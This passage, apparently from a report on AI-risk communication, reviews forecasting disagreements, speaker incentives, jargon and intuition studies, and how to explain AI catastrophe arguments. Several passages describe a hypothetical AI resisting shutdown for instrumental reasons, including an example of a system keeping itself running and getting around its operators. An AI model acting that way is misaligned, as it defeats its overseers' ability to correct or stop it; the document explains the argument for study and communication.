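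Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on long-run questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Their evidence is that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. If this is right, the failure to converge is partly psychological, but this explanation fits the most worried participants better than it fits the skeptics.

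People can also reason well and still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Two people with different priors can share all their evidence, apply Bayes' rule perfectly and reach different conclusions.

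In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group who disagreed more sharply. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports on 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants. The concerned participants were all experts whom the project's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. Both groups read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

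| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, huge loss of population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

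Even the small movement in the first two rows had little to do with argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, during the project and afterwards. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the skeptics generally did not. The skeptics' approach is close to Alexander's policy, except that they were good forecasters who had studied the arguments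 for weeks.

The skeptics said they would worry more if an independent evaluator such as METR found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the concerned group would worry less if no evaluator had found this by 2030. But the two sides expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, even though this was one of the best questions they could think of.

Part of the gap comes from the definition. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That excluded a future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI systems they can never again control, which would be an AI catastrophe as this report uses the term. The skeptics also took small risks seriously. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25%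 chance.

People also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of catastrophe

Some of these forecasters can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

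Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts by less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

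These large errors don't by themselves show that the superforecasters' 0.12% is also far too low. An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive. The skeptics in the collaboration already put the chance of arrival at 90%, and raising that to 100% turns 0.12% into 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which mathematics benchmarks don't test.

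Speed matters more if a skeptic was relying on a slow transition. Suppose they gave a 2% chance that AI would displace humans as the main force in the world before 2100, and considered catastrophe possible only in that case. If rapid progress raised the 2% to 20%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, which is still far below the concerned group's 20%.

Benchmark progress is also different from change in the world, which the skeptics expected to be slow. Most forecasters predicted that AI would not have had large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

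The errors weaken one reason for accepting the superforecasters' estimate, which is their reputation for accuracy. They earned it mostly on short-range questions about politics and world events, and that accuracy did not carry over well to AI. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so it makes sense to trust the experts more about the next benchmark. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks. That comparison is limited because the resolved questions also covered carbon capture, hydrogen prices and weapons, so someone could have scored well overall while being badly wrong about AI.

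Some of the most alarmed forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years, and found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to 75% in July. Their scenario came closer than most forecasts, but neither its accuracy about pace nor the superforecasters' errors test either group's views on danger.

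### Distrust of the speaker

A listener may doubt the person making the argument without having an opinion about its premises. Many of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings work as advertising even when sincere, because a technology that could end civilization can presumably also handle routine tasks such as email. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had written that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a real danger can also be good for business, especially when Anthropic and OpenAI are looking towards trillion-dollar stock market listings.

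It is less clear whether the warnings do help sales. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which suggests the companies don't expect fear to win over customers. Warnings might still impress investors, but they can also lead to regulation.

Bayes' rule shows how far a listener should discount a warning from someone who profits by giving it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chief executive would warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it were not, because warnings make the product sound powerful. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real should move to about 14%. If the executive would give the warning just as readily in both cases, the listener should stay at 10%. The motive to sell does not justify going below 10%, which would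 make sense only if the executive were less likely to give the warning when the danger was real than when it was not.

Testimony counts for more when the speaker gives something up to offer it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Suppose a researcher would resign in protest with a probability of 3% if the danger were real and 0.5% if it were not. A resignation is then six times as likely if the danger is real, and it should move the same listener from 10% to 40%. But this applies only if the listener was watching this researcher in particular. Among 1,000 such researchers acting independently, at least one would almost certainly resign in either case, so learning that somebody had resigned would tell the listener very little. The number of resignations would be much stronger evidence, since about 30 people would leave if the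 danger were real and about five if it were not. Even then, such a sacrifice mainly shows that the speaker is sincere, and people who join an AI company because they expect AI to transform the world may be sincere and mistaken.

Doubts about motive don't apply to speakers with nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and others who do not share AI executives' interests also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all learned the argument from the same few books.

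Reassurance can also come from people with a stake in AI. Nick Clegg, who dismissed much of the talk about AI's future powers as speculative, was an executive at Meta, which builds AI and would have to obey any new rules. A listener who discounts Anthropic's warnings because the company sells AI should discount Clegg's reassurance for the same reason.

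## What helps when the argument is too complicated to follow?

Ben read the paragraph about the warehouse system twice and still couldn't connect its aim to the off switch. He can't say which premise he doubts, as skeptics who have studied the argument about AI catastrophe can, because he never saw how the premises fit together. A better explanation might help him, but the right one depends on why he got lost. The argument may have had too many premises for him to keep track of, or used words he didn't know. It may also have relied on a process such as exponential growth, which most people misjudge even when they know every word in the description.

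### Keeping track of the premises

A writer can number the premises and ask the reader to assign a probability to each. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI within a decade, a 60% chance that it pursues long-term goals, a 30% chance that its builders fail to give it the right ones, and a 70% chance that it then kills everyone or does something about as bad.

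0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

The answer is about 6%, although the reader thought three of the four steps at least as likely as not. So someone can find an argument plausible and still think its conclusion is probably false. The list also shows which disagreements matter most. Doubling the 30% doubles the total, while raising the 70% to 100% adds less than three percentage points.

The multiplication works only with conditional probabilities, which means that each number must assume that all the earlier steps have happened:

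P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

In the formula, the probability that engineers give an AI the wrong goals refers to a superintelligent system with long-term goals, which might be much harder to train and check than today's chatbots. A reader who pictures a chatbot may say 30%. If the same reader would say 60% for the superintelligent system, the total is about 13%. The estimate for that system could also be lower than the one for chatbots, since companies that manage to build superintelligence may by then understand their systems better than they do now.

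A critic can make almost any story look improbable by dividing it into more steps. Four steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 41%, but ten steps at 80% give 11%. If the ten steps only subdivide the original four, the story is still 41% likely, so each step should average about 91%. Readers may not make this adjustment, because 80% seems like a cautious answer to any single question.

A list of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. Suppose there are three independent routes, with probabilities of 6%, 5% and 4%. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that none does:

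1 − (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96) = 0.14

So the total risk is about 14%, more than twice the risk from the first route alone. Real routes are seldom independent, since most require someone to build very capable AI, but sharing a premise may lower the total less than one would expect. Two routes at 6.3% each combine to 12.2% if they are independent, and to 11.8% if both depend on the same 50% chance that superintelligence arrives. Describing the same route in a second way doesn't add to the risk.

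A numbered list will help Ben only if it includes the step he is missing, which is the kind that speakers often leave out.

### Words the reader doesn't know

Someone who can follow four premises in plain English may still give up at "instrumental convergence". One remedy is to define the term. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*. They had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. A random half read paragraphs with ten technical terms each, and the other half read the same paragraphs with plain words in place of those terms. About half the people given the technical version could hover over a term to see a definition, which used the same words as the plain version.

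People then rated how easily they had processed the text on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Adding definitions made no measurable difference to these ratings, even though they gave readers the same information as the plain text. Perhaps many people didn't look at them. The study didn't test comprehension, so the definitions could have helped people understand the text without making it easier to read. Understanding matters more than ease for Ben, who is willing to read a paragraph twice.

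Readers who found the text harder also resisted it more (agreeing, for example, that it had tried to pressure them), thought the technologies riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues interpret this as a chain in which difficulty causes resistance, which raises perceived risk. The estimated effect along this chain was small, about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for both risk and support. Readers also answered the questions about risk before those about resistance, so the survey can't show whether the resistance came before the perceived risk.

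A technology seems more dangerous when its description is hard to read. A campaigner might be tempted to write badly for this reason, but any fear this adds would not reflect the actual danger, because technical terms make a text harder to read whether or not the technology is dangerous.

Hillary Shulman, who worked on that study, also led *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). It again found that definitions did not make jargon easy to process, and it linked jargon to lower interest in science and a weaker sense of belonging among people who care about it. Both studies had 650 participants, who may be the same people, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, Shulman concludes that communicators are wrong to think defining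 their terms is enough and advises them to drop jargon when they address the public.

Sometimes readers need the technical term, if only to recognize it elsewhere. McDonnell, Barker and Wieman (2015) tried teaching the idea first and the term afterwards. Half the students in a large first-year biology course prepared for class with the usual reading, and half with a version that replaced the new terms with everyday language. Both groups then learned the concepts and terms together in the same class. According to a blog at the University of British Columbia, where the research took place, students who had started with everyday language understood the concepts much better. A writer on AI could likewise describe how money and computing power help with almost any aim before mentioning that researchers call this instrumental convergence.

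*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* found that avoiding jargon did not necessarily make readers overconfident in their ability to judge an unfamiliar subject, which is a possible risk of plain language. Avoiding jargon also improved readers' view of the communicator's integrity.

### Processes that intuition gets wrong

If a bathtub's tap runs at 10 liters a minute and its drain removes 5, the water rises. Turning the tap down to 8 slows the rise, but the water keeps rising until the inflow is down to 5. The water is a stock, and the tap and drain are flows. People often get such problems wrong, even when they concern something as familiar as a bathtub or a bank account. Government borrowing works the same way. The deficit is a flow and the national debt is a stock, so a government that cuts its deficit in half still adds to its debt.

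Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, gave 212 MIT graduate students a description of how emissions affect the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and asked what emissions would have to do for that amount to stabilize. Most thought it could stabilize while emissions stayed above the rate at which natural processes remove the gas. That is impossible, just as a bathtub can't stop filling while water runs in faster than it drains. The students seem to have expected the amount of gas to follow the path of emissions, levelling off when emissions do. Someone who believes this can accept that climate change is serious and still see no hurry, because a small cut later would appear to be enough.

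The students were highly educated and had the relevant facts in front of them, so simpler words would probably not have helped. Sterman's group has instead built climate simulators, which MIT News describes as a way to help policymakers and business leaders grasp the problem. Users can change emissions and see the effect on the atmosphere.

A listener could make the same mistake with an argument about AI by assuming that hiring more safety researchers must reduce the number of unsolved safety problems. But if new systems create problems faster than researchers solve them, the backlog grows even as the research speeds up. Whether this is happening at AI companies is a question of fact, but a listener who confuses the stock with the flow won't see why it matters.

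Exponential growth misleads people too. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a well-known puzzle about algae that double every day and cover a pond after 60 days. They cover half of it on day 59, which surprises many people. A week before the pond is covered, the algae cover less than 1% of it, and someone looking at it then might reasonably think there was plenty of time.

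Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, studied this error during the second half of March 2020, when American coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. They first asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

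In a second experiment, a random half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more.

The third experiment is more informative, because both groups received the same facts. Everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group did so straight away, while the other first estimated the number at four dates in between, three days apart. Cases would double five times in those 15 days, multiplying by 32. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher than the first group's, and its members also supported social distancing more. The difference came from working through the doublings one at a time.

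Earlier researchers had found this bias very hard to correct, even when they paid people for accurate answers. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the virus threatened them personally and was constantly in the news. If so, the remedy may work less well for a danger that people consider remote. The statistical evidence for the differences in support was also only moderately strong, since chance alone would produce gaps that large about 2% of the time. But *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* reports a similar result from Germany, where short educational prompts reduced the bias and increased approval of the restrictions.

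Higher estimates aren't always more accurate. Coronavirus cases soon stopped doubling every three days because people changed their behavior and governments imposed lockdowns. The same caution applies to AI. If the length of the tasks an AI system can complete doubled every six months, it would grow from one hour today to 64 hours in three years. Working through the doublings helps a listener see what the assumption implies, but it gives them no reason to believe that the doubling will continue.

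### Explaining the mechanism

Few people who accept that the planet is warming can say how it happens. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) surveyed 270 people in San Diego and found that 80% accepted global warming, but only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat. Nobody explained the central point, that energy reaches the Earth mostly as visible light and leaves as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb the infrared light, so the energy leaves more slowly. When people add more of these gases, the energy leaves even more slowly and the Earth warms.

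Ranney and Clark expanded this explanation to about 400 words, which takes less than two minutes to read, and tested participants before and after they read it. In two of the experiments, they tested the participants again several days later.

| Readers | Measure | Before | Right after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students | Knowledge of the mechanism (0–9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
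| 80 Berkeley students | Acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| 38 online workers | Knowledge of the mechanism (0–9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 38 online workers | Acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The students gained about half of the knowledge they lacked, but moved only 12% of the remaining distance towards full acceptance. High school students who had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism still showed gains 34 days later. A group that also estimated six important climate statistics and then learned the true values retained roughly twice as much of what they had learned about the mechanism.

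Most of these experiments lacked a comparison group that read about something else. Taube, Ranney and colleagues added one in *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*. They randomly assigned 178 people, mostly German speakers, to read the 400-word explanation, a simpler version that compared the atmosphere to a greenhouse, or an unrelated text about communication research. Average knowledge was 4.6 after the full explanation, 3.4 after the simpler one and 2.2 after the unrelated text, but acceptance was almost identical, at 7.00, 7.05 and 6.97 out of 9.

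This result doesn't quite contradict the earlier one. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance is about a third of a point either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the one at Berkeley. But in another experiment with 219 people, a video about the mechanism raised acceptance by 0.20 points and a video about the consequences of climate change raised it by 0.21, although only the first taught people the mechanism. People who watched neither video barely changed. So the increase may have come from something the videos had in common, such as the plain message that humans are causing the warming, or from participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted to hear.

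Ranney and Clark also showed that true information can move people away from the truth. They gave Berkeley students accurate but cherry-picked figures about global warming, such as the slight cooling between 1940 and 1975. Two such figures lowered the students' average acceptance of global warming from 6.5 to 6.2, and students who saw eight ended at 5.9. Ranney and Clark expect people who know the mechanism of warming to be harder to mislead in this way, because no rival mechanism explains the observations as well. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

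Explaining the greenhouse effect should bring most readers closer to the experts' view, because physicists agree that greenhouse gases absorb infrared light. Explaining how an AI might come to resist its operators should help readers understand the argument about AI catastrophe, but some of them will reasonably conclude that it doesn't work, since researchers themselves disagree about whether training will produce single-minded systems with the wrong goals.

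### Does knowing more science divide people?

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence against relying on explanation. The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,540 Americans to rate the risk from climate change between 0 and 10, and tested their general scientific knowledge and their skill with numbers. People with better scores were very slightly less concerned. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, less concerned people answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly on average, and more concerned people answered 12.3. If people were unconcerned because they didn't understand the science, those with better scores should have been more concerned.

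That tiny average difference combined two opposite trends. Egalitarian communitarians, who favor equality and collective responsibility, were a little more concerned the higher they scored. Hierarchical individualists, who respect established ranks and dislike interference with private choices, were a little less concerned. The two groups' average ratings were far apart, at 7.4 and 3.15, and the gap was widest among those who scored highest.

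Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is rational for each person. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends, while his opinion makes no difference to the climate. People who are good with evidence may also be especially good at finding reasons for what their group already believes. The researchers called this explanation provisional and called for experiments to test it. *Polarized climate change beliefs* (2022) tested it and found the same pattern, but little sign that scientific knowledge causes people to interpret evidence in their own side's favor. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* found that across many issues, basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed about science.

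The results of the survey and the 400-word experiments can both hold. Kahan and colleagues compared different people at one moment and tested general knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Ranney and Clark taught the same people one specific mechanism and measured how they changed. If an explanation raised everyone's rating by 0.3 points, the hierarchical individualists would go from 3.15 to 3.45 and the egalitarian communitarians from 7.4 to 7.7, leaving the gap between them at 4.25 points.

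The disagreement is about whether explanation helps both sides equally. Ranney and Clark found no link between how conservative the online workers were and how much they changed, but with 38 people they could have missed a moderate one. Taube and colleagues cite an independent laboratory that adapted the explanation and found the largest effect among conservatives. So there is little evidence that explaining the mechanism worsens polarization, but also little reason to expect it to close a gap that large. Kahan himself said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012) that more information can help if no group feels that accepting it would be a betrayal.

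AI has divided Americans less than climate change has, though concern about extinction from AI has risen among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. If that gap grows, an explanation that would have helped Ben in 2026 may later fail because of who seems to be giving it.

### Simplifying without losing the argument

Shortening an argument usually means leaving something out, and the writer may leave out a part the argument depends on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI catastrophe, argues in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* that a clear argument has to begin with something the audience already accepts. He gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation to someone who has never learned why simplicity counts in a theory's favor. The listener isn't persuaded and thinks the biologist is arrogant, while the biologist decides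 the listener is an idiot.

In *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, LessWrong user jemist complains that writers on AI risk shorten Yudkowsky's kind of argument without rethinking it. Some of jemist's examples come from the short texts in the AI Impacts poll. One packs so many new ideas into a sentence that a newcomer would understand each word but not the whole. In another, an orangutan controls juice with a stick while humans control the orangutan, which jemist thinks sounds as if aliens wrote it. The orangutan's tool use is also irrelevant to the point that a more intelligent species can dominate a less intelligent one.

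Simplifying an argument can create a new misunderstanding. A friend of jemist's made a poster to explain the difference between narrow AI, which does one task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do many. The poster showed AGI making a chess program, and jemist's partner took it to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs.

These are one person's impressions, as jemist admits, and readers disagreed with some of them. One preferred the original question, whether orangutans should have invented humans, because it made the comparison with AI more direct. Another objected to the argument itself, because he or she thought the history of apes is no evidence about AI, however it is worded. When jemist rewrote a passage to say that a computer learns to produce desired "outputs", a commenter pointed out that most people don't use that word. A drama teacher estimated that only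 about 10 of the 100 people he regularly meets would understand even the improved versions if given 20 seconds.

The following sentence is typical of how specialists write about shutdown.

> A misaligned agent will have instrumental reasons to avoid shutdown, so the off switch is not a reliable safeguard.

A writer who wants to make it easier might produce this.

> An AI might not want us to turn it off, and then we couldn't stop it.

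The easier sentence uses only familiar words, but it omits the reason a machine would try to stay on. "Instrumental" meant that staying on is useful for some other goal. Without that explanation, the reader has to guess, and will probably imagine that the machine fears death. Someone who knows that software has no such fear can then reasonably dismiss the argument, although the specialist never relied on that fear. The easier sentence also changes "not reliable" to "couldn't stop it", which is a stronger claim. A longer version can keep both the reason and the weaker claim.

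> A company tells an AI system to keep its website running. The system can plan ahead, and it works out that if someone turns it off, nobody will be there to fix the site when it crashes. Staying on is therefore part of a good plan for the job, even though nobody asked for it and the system isn't afraid. The company can train the system to let people turn it off. But if that training fails unnoticed and the system is clever enough to get around its operators, the off switch may not work when they need it.

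This version is about five times as long as the specialist's sentence and contains no technical terms. It includes the step Ben was missing. A skeptic can also dispute specific claims in it, such as that the training would fail or that nobody would notice. But it takes longer to read, and Anna, who stopped at the word "warehouses", might not get past the website.

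## What helps when the claim is too unfamiliar to seem possible?

Ben was missing a step in the argument about the off switch. Carla understands every step and still dismisses the conclusion. A clearer explanation won't help her, because she doubts the conclusion only because she has never seen a machine resist shutdown outside films.

A newcomer to effective altruism described a similar reaction on the movement's online forum in 2022. The newcomer first read about AI risk in the story of the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Next came "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it suddenly leaves humanity behind. Both ideas were so far from the newcomer's picture of the world that more reading seemed pointless, and the newcomer decided that this was "stupid" and stopped without weighing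 the arguments.

A blogger's essay later made the newcomer reconsider. It left out self-improvement, advanced nanotechnology and superhuman manipulation, and relied on what people already believe about computers, such as that they are fast, remember a great deal and can out-plan the best humans at chess. One person's experience proves little, but a speaker loses nothing by starting from familiar premises, and doing so is honest as long as the argument holds without the omitted parts. The four-step argument doesn't need nanotechnology. But a speaker whose own fears depend on an AI improving itself overnight would be hiding the real reason for them by leaving that out.

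### Are strange claims usually false?

Carla is using what some writers on AI risk call the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that whatever sounds absurd is false. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, points out that people who call an idea silly rarely work out how probable it is, and that intuition is often badly wrong about matters outside past experience.

But a claim's strangeness is also evidence against it. When researchers repeated large numbers of published studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences, only 36% to 62% of the results held up, according to *Predicting replicability*. Surprising results seem to do worse, although *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* found only inconclusive statistical support for this. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine studies as evidence that people can sense the future. *Replications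 in Comparative Cognition* argues that the effect's implausibility was the clearest sign that it would not replicate.

A skeptic can argue from the base rate, which is how often claims as strange as AI catastrophe turn out to be true. If one in 100 such claims is true, the prior odds are 1:99. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. So the strangeness of a claim is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but not a reason to ignore the evidence.

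It is much harder to say which cases are similar. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that estimates should start there. This can't be right if taken literally, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever change the estimate. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, avoids the problem by adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't:

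estimated probability = (times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, mentions about 100 major inventions since farming began, none of which killed humanity. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1% that the next one will. The essay also mentions about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of human or human ancestor replaced its predecessor, and from those the rule gives a probability of about 93% that the next such species will do the same. Neither comparison is close, because no earlier invention could make plans, and many of those ancestors probably evolved into their successors rather than being killed by them. Choosing between the comparisons requires deciding whether AI is more like a printing press or a rival species, which means returning to the original argument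 about AI catastrophe.

Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Memetic Judo #1* points out that people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence for the skeptic, since people would have been around to witness those disasters.

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* adds a subtler reason to distrust ideas from science fiction: a bad idea usually disappears unless it makes a good story. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas about the future are sound, and a tenth of the sound ideas and a tenth of the unsound ones appear in films. The public hears about every sound idea from experts, but hears about unsound ones only from films. People then know of 100 sound ideas and 90 unsound ones, so an idea they have heard of has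 a 53% chance of being sound. If they learn that it appears in a film, the chance drops to 10%.

That is a big drop, but only back to 10%, the share of sound ideas among the original 1,000. The link with a film only cancels the credit an idea gets for being well known. Someone who has also heard the idea from researchers has separate evidence for it.

The essay's author still guessed that the risk was around 60%. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, estimated a 4% chance both that AI wipes out humanity and that people can do something about it, which he considers high enough for some people to work on the problem. Both writers took the strangeness of the claim seriously without concluding that the risk was near zero.

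Several readers of the formal defence replied that such rules of thumb are good for deciding which arguments deserve a hearing, but should count for less once a person has heard the arguments. But one commenter on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* knew the arguments and still found six of the rules compelling, including that people who predict technological doom have usually been wrong and that the danger has no basis in experience with existing AI. The field's history gives some support to these doubts. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) recounts how AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. However, most recent forecasts of AI progress turned out to be too low.

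### Dread and the unknown

Unfamiliar dangers often frighten people more than familiar ones. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new and controllable they were. Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, summarized most of the ratings. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on the unknown if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The public's ratings of risk depended mainly on dread, whereas experts' ratings followed the number of deaths they expected each year.

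*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) describes AI as a typical case of a hazard that is high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, so it ought to alarm people on both counts. It doesn't alarm Carla, because she doesn't yet regard AI catastrophe as a hazard. Slovic's respondents rated hazards from a list, so they never had to decide whether the hazards were possible.

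Making AI more familiar could have opposite effects on someone who finds an AI catastrophe too unfamiliar to seem possible. If she used an AI system that booked her travel and answered her email, she might find it easier to imagine one acting without supervision. But she might also come to think of AI as being as harmless as a microwave oven.

### Specialists who don't know the argument

Many AI experts don't know the argument well either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The abstract misreads these answers and says that only 21% had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, or had only heard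 of it.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether they thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

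Even the clearer correlation could reflect worry leading to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, who would be both familiar with the terms and worried. An expert can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence," but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

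If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, introducing people to the claim should help. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read, three warnings and an ordinary news article about AI, and found no statistically significant effect on their beliefs. This is a weak test, because only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes.

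In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI risk by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred technical texts by other machine-learning researchers and gave Carlsmith's philosophical treatment the lowest ratings. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and less speculation.

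But their favorite, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, said little about catastrophe, so they may have liked it because its claims were easier to accept. Some may also have liked it because a colleague they respected wrote it. The pilot didn't measure whether anyone's mind changed, so it shows what this audience likes to read but not what would persuade it.

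### Repeating the claim

The simplest way to make a claim familiar is to repeat it. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the average effect of repetition on perceived truth was 0.37 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of 64% of it. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising with repetition,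 but the second exposure raised it most.

Repetition increases belief in true and false statements about equally. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, it even makes people who accept climate science more inclined to believe claims against it. Belief gained this way doesn't depend on the evidence, so the audience becomes more confident but not better calibrated.

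Repetition may not work on Carla, because it doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. It is more likely to affect listeners who already find AI catastrophe fairly plausible.

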